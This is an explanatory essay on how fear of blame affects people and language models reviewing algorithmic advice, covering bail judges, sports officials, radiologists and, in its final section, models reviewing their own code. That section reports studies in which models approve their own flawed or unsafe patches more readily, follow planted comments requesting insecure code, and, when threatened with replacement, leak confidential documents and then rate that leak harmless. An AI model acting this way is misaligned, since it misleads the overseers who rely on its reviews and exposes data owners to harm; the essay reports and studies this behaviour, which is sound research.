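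This limits how much the newly used ratings can explain. At the cut-off between moderate and high, the rating can account for at most the old 6.5-point gap. Judges used ratings in only 80% of cases then, so the rating's full effect is at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points. The other 20% of cases therefore contribute at most 0.2 × 8.1, or about 1.6 points, to the estimate of 6.2. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation, meaning the recommendation makes lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common among these marginal cases. The real uncertainty is wider because this range excludes sampling error, which is considerable with so few cases from before the law.

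Another check avoids this arithmetic by using only defendants who faced just a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero, with no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. A judge would know from the phone call that they were low-risk, so the rating added almost no information. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. New information about risk probably doesn't explain that rise.

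### A cheaper mistake

If a recommendation only conveys information, it should not affect judges who already know the rating. Albright therefore proposes that the recommendation changed how much criticism they would face for a mistake. Her model is a version of the reviewer's threshold, with money bail in place of blocking. The judge requires money bail when the chance of misconduct exceeds h × Cb / Cm, where Cb is the criticism for jailing someone and Cm is the criticism for releasing someone who then commits misconduct. The new term, h, is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail.

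In the model, nobody criticises a judge who required money bail if the defendant pays it and then reoffends, because the judge's caution looks justified. The model also treats excessive caution as an invisible mistake, because nobody can learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. McKay points out that lenders and mental health workers face the same imbalance, which may make them too strict.

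Suppose h = 0.5, Cb = 1 and Cm = 5. The judge then requires money bail from anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If a recommendation lets the judge pass half the blame to the legislature, Cm falls to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance now goes home without paying, although the judge has learned nothing new about them. High-risk defendants get no recommendation, so their threshold should stay the same. In the data, judges treated them much as before.

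Albright measured the judges' decisions, but not the blame they received or expected. The idea that they were sharing blame is an inference from their behaviour, and other explanations fit the same figures. Even without fearing blame, judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought it right to defer to the elected lawmakers it came from, or because agreeing was less trouble than giving a reason. In the April 2025 version of the paper, Albright attributes the effect to reduced liability, while a more recent abstract attributes it more broadly to a change in the cost of certain decisions.

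The direct evidence on blame is anecdotal. Albright cites a report that New York judges routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. She also cites a school therapist who could not imagine ignoring a system that rated a student as high-risk. Both anecdotes suggest that professionals think about protecting themselves from blame, but the New York judges were describing a legal requirement, which is a better excuse than advice they were free to reject. Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and found that they used risk scores strategically.

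### Whether the public accepts the excuse

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether an algorithm protects a judge from public blame. In their first study, two American samples of 923 and 1,842 people read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then killed a pedestrian in another crash. In one version, the judge decided alone. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge.

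Participants blamed a judge who received the algorithm's advice more than one who decided alone. The increase was about 9% of the scale for a judge who followed its advice to grant probation and about 6% for one who rejected its advice to imprison the driver, a difference that could have been due to chance. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm.

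In a second study, with 1,423 new participants, the extra blame was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The safest reading is that following an algorithm makes little difference to how much the public blames a judge.

Participants varied around this average. When the judge overrode the algorithm, those who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted experts least. A judge whose critics respect experts may therefore have good reason to fear overriding the algorithm. There was also some evidence that people blamed judges for following the algorithm because they thought the judges should have relied more on their own judgment, but Ozer and colleagues warn that this result is not very robust.

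The survey weakens the blame-sharing account of Kentucky but does not refute it. Judges act on the blame they expect, and they may expect protection that the public would not give them. A Kentucky judge could also point to a law, whereas the survey's algorithm was developed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts, so participants were not choosing between a judge and a legislature. A survey of the general public also does not show how a newspaper, an election opponent or a jury in a malpractice case would react.

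Elections provide some evidence of how judges respond to real scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges may have followed the recommendations to protect themselves from blame, or they may have wanted to look tough, since the algorithm recommended the tough choice for these defendants. In Kentucky the recommendation favoured leniency, so a wish to look tough cannot explain why judges followed it.

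### When judges overrule the algorithm

Kentucky's judges still often rejected the recommendation. Lenient bail rose 15 points from 31%, which implies that they demanded money from about half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. An increase in lenient bail does not necessarily reduce incarceration much, because some of those defendants would have paid bail and been released anyway.

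Whether frequent overrides are a sign of healthy human oversight depends on how well judges choose which cases to override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrode a risk algorithm in both directions. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who had released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Because the release rate is the same, the comparison measures how well judges distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk defendants, not how strict they are.

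Overriding an algorithm can increase misconduct even if the release rate stays the same. In an invented example, a judge and an algorithm each release 80 of 100 defendants. The judge jails ten people whom the algorithm would have released, each with a 10% chance of misconduct, and releases ten whom it would have jailed, each with a 40% chance. The judge's choices lead to three more cases of misconduct on average (10 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.1). The swap is worthwhile only if the judge has information showing that the ten people released in the swap are safer than their scores suggest.

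Most judges seem to have lacked such knowledge. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. On average, overriding raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Because cases reached judges more or less at random, they could use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate the risk of people whom stricter judges had jailed. The estimates also assume that judges are only trying to prevent misconduct, as the law requires, so a judge who released a riskier defendant out of sympathy would count as having made a mistake. But the results were similar for different types of misconduct and for defendants of different races and ages, which makes it less likely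 that such motives explain them.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups were about equally experienced, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

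If fear of blame discourages overrides, it could improve the decisions of most of these judges but waste the best judges' knowledge. An organisation that uses AI could check for the same pattern by recording how each reviewer's overrides turn out.

### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

The Kentucky judges saw the algorithm's recommendation before they decided, whereas in professional tennis the officials make their calls first and a machine is used to check them. In 2006, the sport began using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where a ball landed, to review officials' calls. Players can challenge a few calls in each set. A screen then shows the ball's landing point to the whole stadium, and if the officials were wrong, Hawk-Eye's result replaces their call.

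*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' original calls in 109 matches before players could use Hawk-Eye to challenge them and 589 matches after. Hawk-Eye was already recording ball positions at some tournaments in the earlier period, so the researchers knew which calls were wrong in both periods.

Officials started calling more close balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Across all balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 points, which could have been chance. The officials' mix of mistakes changed, but they did not become careless because a machine would catch their mistakes.

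This may be because the rules make an "out" call more awkward to reverse than an "in" call, which gave officials a reason to avoid such reversals. An "out" call stops the rally, so if it was wrong, the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Reversing a wrong "in" call usually just settles who won the point.

The correction rates support this explanation. Review corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls, so officials who simply wanted to minimise reversals should have called more balls "out", not fewer. If a ball is equally likely to be in or out, an official who cares only about reversals should call it "in" only if having an "out" call reversed is more than about 1.5 times (34/22) as unpleasant as having an "in" call reversed.

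Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and the two samples included different events. Among events that appeared in both periods, the shift went in the same direction but could have been chance (p = 0.15). Evidence from within matches helps. After a public reversal, officials' later close calls moved away from the mistake the machine had just corrected, and they moved further when that mistake was a wrong "out" call.

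Baseball provides a more direct measure of strictness and discrimination. In 2026, Major League Baseball started letting players challenge an umpire's ruling on whether a pitch had passed through the strike zone, the area over home plate where a pitch counts against the batter. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026. They estimated where umpires placed the edge of the zone, which measures strictness, and how sharply their calls changed from ball to strike there, which measures discrimination.

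In 2026, the edge of the umpires' strike zone moved inwards, towards the machine's zone, by more than the earlier trend predicted. The edge kept getting sharper at about the same rate as before. For the most common type of fastball, umpires called strikes on 25% of pitches just outside the zone, down from an average of 42% in earlier years, and made about as many errors as before on pitches just inside it. For changeups, a slower pitch, they also called fewer strikes just outside the zone, but their error rate just inside it rose from 13% to 18%. Umpires also treated star batters and other batters more alike than before.

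The league redefined the strike zone in the same season that every umpire came under review at once. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the new definition, but they do not claim that review alone caused the shift. They also found that after the machine changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game. They could no longer detect this adjustment by the start of the umpire's next game, although they could not rule out a small lasting effect.

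## Radiologists, AI and the fault juries find

Radiologists, who interpret medical scans, are more personally accountable for the result than most people who review AI output. Many now work with an AI system that flags the scans it classes as abnormal. The radiologist accepts or rejects the AI's finding and signs the report. If the report misses a disease, the patient can sue the radiologist, who may have to pay damages.

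Diagnostic errors featured in 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. These figures come from an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years, described in AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. Payments in radiology cases averaged about $344,000 between 2010 and 2025.

Malpractice liability is a form of outcome accountability, because patients rarely sue unless something has gone wrong. Jurors are still supposed to judge the process, by deciding whether the radiologist used the care and skill that radiologists ordinarily use, but they may find it hard to ignore the outcome. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits in Illinois, as explaining that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it too and are reluctant to excuse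 a trained radiologist for missing it. The radiologist is in a worse position if an AI flagged the abnormality, because the flag came before the mistake.

### A missed brain bleed

In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which 1,334 American adults acted as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality that turned out to be cancer, and the patient died after treatment was delayed.

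The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used an AI system that either caught the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either did or did not learn how often the system was wrong.

In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided against the radiologist when there was no AI, 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% did when the AI had caught it. At most about 270 people read each version, so the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, but the increase to nearly 75% is too large for that.

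Jurors were more lenient toward radiologists when they knew the AI's error rate. When an AI misses something, the relevant rate is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI calls normal that are abnormal. Half of participants sided against a radiologist who had missed the bleed along with the AI, but only a third did when they were told this rate. Participants who knew how often the AI made mistakes were also more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it when it was correct.

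An AI flag may count against a radiologist because it shows that the bleed was possible to find and that the radiologist dismissed a warning about it. This explanation is simpler than Bernstein's suggestion that people tend to think AI is magic and always right. Jurors who believed that should have treated the lack of a flag as an excellent excuse for missing the bleed, but it made little difference until they learned the error rate.

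A follow-up experiment used the same brain bleed case to test whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that can make a bleed worse, and suffered permanent brain damage.

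For half the participants, the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. For the others, the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it, and reached the same wrong answer both times. In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 people (75%) found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the other group. The harm and the final mistake were identical, so participants were responding to the reading process.

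AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the second figure is close to the earlier result without AI. Reading the scan first therefore seems to remove most of the extra blame for contradicting a correct flag. However, the radiologist who read first also read twice, so the experiment cannot show whether jurors cared about the order or the extra effort. It also did not test cases where the AI missed the bleed too.

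### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

Jurors also seem to favour doctors who follow an AI's advice on treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability.

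*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany. German courts usually rely on an independent medical expert instead of a jury, so the German sample included physicians as well as members of the public.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
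|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A doctor who rejects standard advice departs from both the AI and normal practice, so the low ratings in the second row do not show how much the AI mattered. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. In 2020, Americans rated the standard dose 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference for the unusual dose was also 1.22 points (5.09 − 3.87).

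By 2023, both differences had fallen to 0.42 points. Americans may have become less impressed by AI advice, but the replication also excluded a larger share of its participants, so the two samples may not be comparable. Given the smaller differences, jurors may not always penalise disagreement as heavily as the brain bleed experiments suggest.

The German physicians rated the doctor more generously overall, but they too thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. The protection from agreeing with an AI is therefore not limited to lay juries. When the AI gave unusual advice, the Americans in 2020 rated accepting it somewhat higher than rejecting it, while the three later groups did not clearly prefer either. Rejecting unusual advice therefore gives a doctor no clear protection.

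### What disagreeing costs the radiologist

The mock jurors' verdicts can serve as a proxy for Cm, the radiologist's personal cost of a miss. Suppose a finding of fault costs the radiologist 100 units and every missed bleed goes to trial. If 56% of jurors would find fault, Cm is 56. Let Cb, the cost of reporting a bleed that is not there, be 5. By the rule for the reviewer's threshold, a self-interested radiologist reports a bleed when its probability is above Cb / (Cb + Cm).

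| Situation | Cm | Report a bleed if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56 | 8.2% |
| AI did not flag the scan | 50 | 9.1% |
| AI did not flag it, and jurors know the AI's error rate | 33 | 13.2% |
| AI flagged it, and the radiologist read it once | 75 | 6.3% |
| AI flagged it, and the radiologist had also read it beforehand | 53 | 8.6% |

Suppose the AI flags a scan and the radiologist, after considering the flag, thinks there is a 7% chance that the scan shows a bleed. If the radiologist has read the scan only once, the expected loss is 5.25 (0.07 × 75) for reporting no bleed and 4.65 (0.93 × 5) for reporting one, so the radiologist agrees with the AI. If the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag, the expected loss for reporting no bleed would be only 3.71, so the radiologist would report no bleed.

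The effect is the opposite when the AI does not flag a scan. At a probability of 8.5%, a radiologist working alone would report a bleed, but one whose AI had not flagged the scan would not. This part of the example depends on the small difference between 56% and 50%, which may not be real.

A flag from a good AI system should raise the radiologist's estimate of the chance of a bleed. But it also makes the radiologist more likely to be blamed for missing one, although a missed bleed harms the patient just as much whether or not an AI flagged it. The radiologist therefore has a reason to give the AI's answer more weight than it deserves, which makes the second opinion less independent.

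Telling jurors about error rates only partly solves the problem. It reduces the blame radiologists face for contradicting a flag, but it also protects them when they miss something the AI missed too. In the example, that protection raises the threshold to 13.2%, so the radiologist has less reason to report a bleed that the AI may have missed.

With these numbers, liability changes the decision only for scans within a fairly narrow range of risk. The effect could be larger if radiologists are also blamed less for false alarms when they agreed with the AI, a possibility the jury experiments did not test. If Cb fell from 5 to 3 whenever the AI had flagged a scan, the threshold after a single reading would fall to 3.8%. False alarms can be serious too, since a stroke patient wrongly reported to have a bleed might not get t-PA.

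*Explainability matters* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from legal theory, arguing that opaque AI could give doctors an incentive to follow its output whether or not it is accurate. This would be a kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors depart from good practice to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain bleed experiments, makes the same argument in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He says patients then suffer the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests.

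### How doctors behave

The jury experiments measured how people judge doctors, so they don't show how doctors read scans. Doctors can respond only to the legal risk they perceive. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) cites research that found they often misjudge that risk.

Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary AI system that recommended drug doses. All ten worried that doctors would rely on it too much. One worried about how a lawyer might use a record of whether a doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. But most said they would completely disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. This is the opposite of agreeing with the AI for legal protection, and it may be bad legal strategy, since the mock jurors gave their lowest ratings to doctors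 who rejected standard advice.

A survey of 65 American radiologists who read scans remotely and had access to an AI that looks for brain bleeds found a similar mixture of worry and distrust (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*). About a third (32%) said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, but only 3% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. About 31% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. The AI's answer sometimes arrived late. Some respondents worried about flags that appeared after they had signed the report, and one wrote that the AI could "frame" them.

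The most direct test of whether keeping a record affects doctors' decisions is a small experiment by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results supposedly from an AI system, which the researchers had made wrong for 12 patients. Before one of these three sessions, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would not be kept.

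Eight of the wrong results were flags on patients without cancer. The radiologists recommended needless follow-up for these patients in 51.4% of readings without AI, 80.5% when they thought the AI's results would be deleted, and 86.0% when they thought the results would be kept. Expecting the results to be kept therefore accounted for only 5.5 of the 34.6 percentage points by which needless follow-up rose, or about a sixth. Most of the increase must have had another cause, such as believing the AI.

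Even that sixth is uncertain. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so with eight patients it amounts to about two readings out of 40, although the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them. Real liability might make the record matter more, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions do keep AI findings permanently with the images. Deleting the findings might reduce defensive follow-up, but it would also destroy evidence that a hospital needs to tell whether its radiologists or its AI made better decisions.

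Later experiments with mammograms (breast X-rays) give conflicting evidence on over-referral. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI whose recommendations the researchers had altered in 30% of cases. The radiologists often followed the wrong recommendations. But Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) describes a study by Taib and colleagues that included 14 mammograms an AI had wrongly flagged. Radiologists correctly cleared 39% of these when they used the AI and only 21% when they worked alone. If fear of contradicting a flag had dominated their decisions, they should have cleared fewer with the AI.

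The AI did more harm in Taib's study when it missed a cancer. Radiologists found 71% of those cancers without the AI but only 39% with it. Eye tracking showed they also looked at slightly fewer points per second when using the AI. This fits automation bias better than a calculation about blame, because a radiologist worried only about lawsuits would still have wanted to know whether there was a cancer to report.

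Routine screening also offers little sign that radiologists using AI generally call back too many women. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, German radiologists using AI called back 37.4 of every 1,000 women for more tests, compared with 38.3 without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the women called back, 17.9% had cancer in the AI group and 14.9% in the other. These averages could still hide some defensive callbacks if the AI helped radiologists avoid a similar number of other unnecessary ones.

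*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracks how 389 radiologists at an American hospital system responded to AI over time, using 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year but only 12% in the second.

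The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or become less willing to challenge them. Agreement rates cannot show which without an independent diagnosis for each scan. But even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of all flags while others accepted nearly all of them. They worked for the same hospital system and presumably faced much the same malpractice law, so liability alone cannot explain the difference. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite an experiment by Agarwal and others in which 227 radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

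The evidence that jurors punish doctors for disagreeing with a correct AI is much stronger than the evidence that doctors agree with AI to avoid that punishment. Some doctors clearly worry about it, but whether they change many diagnoses as a result is still unknown.

### Reading the scan first

Reading a scan before seeing the AI's answer could reduce a radiologist's bias as well as the legal risk. Bernstein and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, expect it to prevent anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see, and to reduce automation bias. They present the benefit as theoretical because their jury experiment did not measure diagnostic accuracy. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein acknowledges that reading twice takes longer and says each practice must weigh the extra time against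 the legal benefit.

Many doctors may already prefer this order. Nine of the ten physicians in Mansi and Riedl's study said they would start with the patient's information and look at the AI's recommendation last. But hospital software can make that impossible. In the system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the AI moved flagged scans to the top of the queue and marked them with a bright orange alert, so the radiologist knew the AI's answer before opening the scan. Even if the alert were hidden, the scan's place in the queue would reveal the answer. A hospital would have to accept some delay in getting urgent cases to a radiologist, or have a second radiologist read the flagged scans without knowing why they came first.

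Reading first could also create a new bias. A radiologist who has already recorded "no bleed" might look for reasons to dismiss a correct flag, like the people in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment who defended their earlier positions. The radiologist in the jury experiment may have done this. To test for this bias, researchers could have radiologists read the same scans in both orders and count how often they correct their mistakes after seeing the AI's answer and how often they abandon a correct diagnosis.

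## Language models reviewing their own work

Researchers can test whether a language model defends its own work by asking it to review that work both in the original conversation and in a new one, where it has no record of having produced it, and comparing the verdicts. A similar test is harder to run on radiologists who have already recorded a diagnosis, because they may remember the scan when they see it again. Experiments on models matter in practice because coding agents often review their own changes before anyone else does.

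In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from August 2025, and found that the models often rated an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own. This self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text or code it wrote over that of others. A model may prefer its own code because that code is better. But if it rates the same patch higher when only the patch's place in the conversation changes, the quality of the patch cannot explain the higher rating.

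### One patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues varied where the work appeared in a conversation between a user and a language model. In the fresh-context version, a user's message in a new conversation contained the work, and nothing suggested that the model had written it. In the later-turn version, the work appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model wrote the work and rated it in a single reply. Developers have practical reasons to skip the fresh context, since a follow-up question is simple to add and reuses computation the model has already done.

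The main coding test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with automatic tests. The researchers picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote patches and rated their correctness, and the automatic tests showed which ones worked.

In a second coding test, the researchers planted comments in the code that appeared to be maintainers' requests for something unsafe, such as a database query that an attacker could exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these requests, then asked the model to rate each patch's security risk or decide whether to approve it.

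The computer-use tests included 200 written scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. They also included a simulated company mailbox, in which models threatened with replacement sometimes sent confidential documents to outsiders.

### Faulty patches gained the most

When the model rated its patches in a fresh context, its AUROC for telling working patches from broken ones was 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated them in a later turn and to 0.89 when it rated them in the same turn. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so the model became both more lenient and worse at telling the two apart. These figures come from one comparison, not an average of ten models, and the paper names the model as GPT-5 in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in another.

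The fall has larger consequences than it may seem to. Suppose the ratings of broken and working patches follow bell curves of equal width. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

gap = √2 × z(AUROC)

where z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. The gap is 3.29 at an AUROC of 0.99 and 1.73 at 0.89. A company that tests its reviewer in a fresh context can put the cut-off halfway between the averages, which blocks 95% of broken patches and only 5% of working ones.

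If the company then asks for ratings in the same turn, and the whole change comes from higher ratings for broken patches, the old cut-off blocks only 54% of broken patches. Raising the cut-off could bring that back to 95%, but it would also block 46% of working patches.

In one setting of the security test, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work. Every patch in that test had a flaw, so the result shows that the model missed more flaws but cannot show whether its rate of false alarms changed.

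A few ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. The bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, perhaps because the extra text made the conversation less like the one in which the model had written the code.

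The same model could identify its own broken patches almost perfectly in a fresh context, so an inability to detect the flaws does not explain these results. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing the work acts as a commitment, and that training models to behave consistently may contribute. They leave the mechanism to future research.

The experiments used short, simple conversations, so the bias could be larger or smaller after hours of work on a real project. In the computer-use tests, the researchers also left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action. Some of those refusals may have shown good judgment, so excluding them could make the bias look larger.

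### Labels, and work by other models

Telling a model that it wrote the work made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in fresh conversations, saying either that the model had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A model's average ratings under these labels typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Its estimate of the risk fell much further when the patch appeared earlier in the conversation as its own work.

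A company therefore cannot test for the bias by adding "you wrote this" to a prompt. It also cannot assume that crediting the patch to someone else would remove the bias from the model's answer to a follow-up question, because this comparison of labels used only fresh conversations.

The bias can also disappear when researchers test a model on work it did not write. When they inserted another model's patches as if they were the reviewer's own replies, the AUROC remained 0.99 in both the later-turn and same-turn versions. This counts against the idea that follow-up questions simply raise ratings, since they should have done so whoever wrote the patch. It can also mislead developers, who often test a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples. They would see excellent results and choose a cut-off to match, but that cut-off would let through far more faults when the model reviews its own work.

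The bias can appear even when a model reviews work it did not produce, as it did in the 200 computer-use scenarios. But on ethical essays that the models had not written, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the conversation presented the essay as theirs. The average shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the model's own favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B.

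Merely choosing an answer can also lead a model to rate it more highly. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias in people. Khullar and colleagues had models rate every option in a multiple-choice question, pick one, and rate them all again. The second time, the models rated the option they had picked higher relative to the others. The questions included 1,000 with no correct answer, which helps rule out the explanation that the models had recognised the right one. The effect was weaker and less consistent than the bias in coding.

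### Accepting a correction

If reviewers defend their own work, we would expect them to resist correcting it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with rules that a program could check, such as writing in capital letters or including a particular word. Four mid-tier models wrote drafts that broke one of these rules. For each draft, the researchers found a small edit that fixed the fault without breaking another rule, and asked models whether to accept it.

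Researchers asked the model that wrote each draft to judge edits to it in the original conversation, and asked a different model to judge them in a new conversation. Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there was no sign that models resisted correction more when the draft was their own.

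However, the fresh reviewer always came from another model family, unlike in Khullar and colleagues' comparison. The four author models all had rejection rates between 14% and 18%, while the outside reviewers' rates ranged from 9% to 44%. A lenient author could therefore look normal beside a lenient outside reviewer. Comparing each author with a fresh copy of itself would remove this problem.

The question was also easier in one respect, because a model that overrates its draft may still accept a specific improvement, just as an engineer may declare a change ready and then agree at once when a colleague points out a bug. When authors rejected an edit, they nearly always said it was inadequate or would damage something else. They gave "I prefer the original" as the reason in only one of 39 rejections.

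Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tsui and others in which models corrected errors from outside sources but failed to correct identical errors in their own output. Together with the June 2026 result, this finding suggests that authorship interferes more with noticing a fault than with accepting a correction.

### A taste for documentation

Some apparent self-preference in code comes from style. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had models solve short Python problems and then choose the better of two solutions with authorship hidden. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred its own solutions, and only when the alternative came from DeepSeek-V3. The researchers compared Haiku's choices with those of DeepSeek-V3 and a third model on the same pairs. They then removed comments, descriptions and type labels from the code, gave local variables neutral names, and asked again.

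| Judge | Preferred Claude Haiku's solution: original code | Preferred it: style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.4% | 48.9% |

Claude Haiku chose its own original solution 11.8 percentage points more often than Gemini chose it. After the researchers removed the stylistic differences, the gap was −1.1 points. Nearly all of Claude Haiku's solutions included a description of what the code did, and it also tended to prefer documented code when judging two other models' solutions. Its apparent preference for its own work therefore seems to have been a preference for documented code.

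The models were also poor at recognising their own work. When shown one solution and asked whether they had written it, they scored between 49% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 never said yes in 1,668 attempts. Yet a simple program trained to identify GPT-5's code could still do so with more than 90% accuracy after the style had been removed.

This is hard to reconcile with Khullar and colleagues' inference that models recognise their own answers in some way. They based it on the finding that the bias weakened when the patch came from elsewhere. Perhaps a model can respond to familiar text without being able to report that it wrote it. Researchers could test this by removing the model's style from its patch before asking for a rating in a later turn. If the bias disappeared, familiar style would be a likely cause. Otherwise, something else about the conversation or the patch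 must be responsible.

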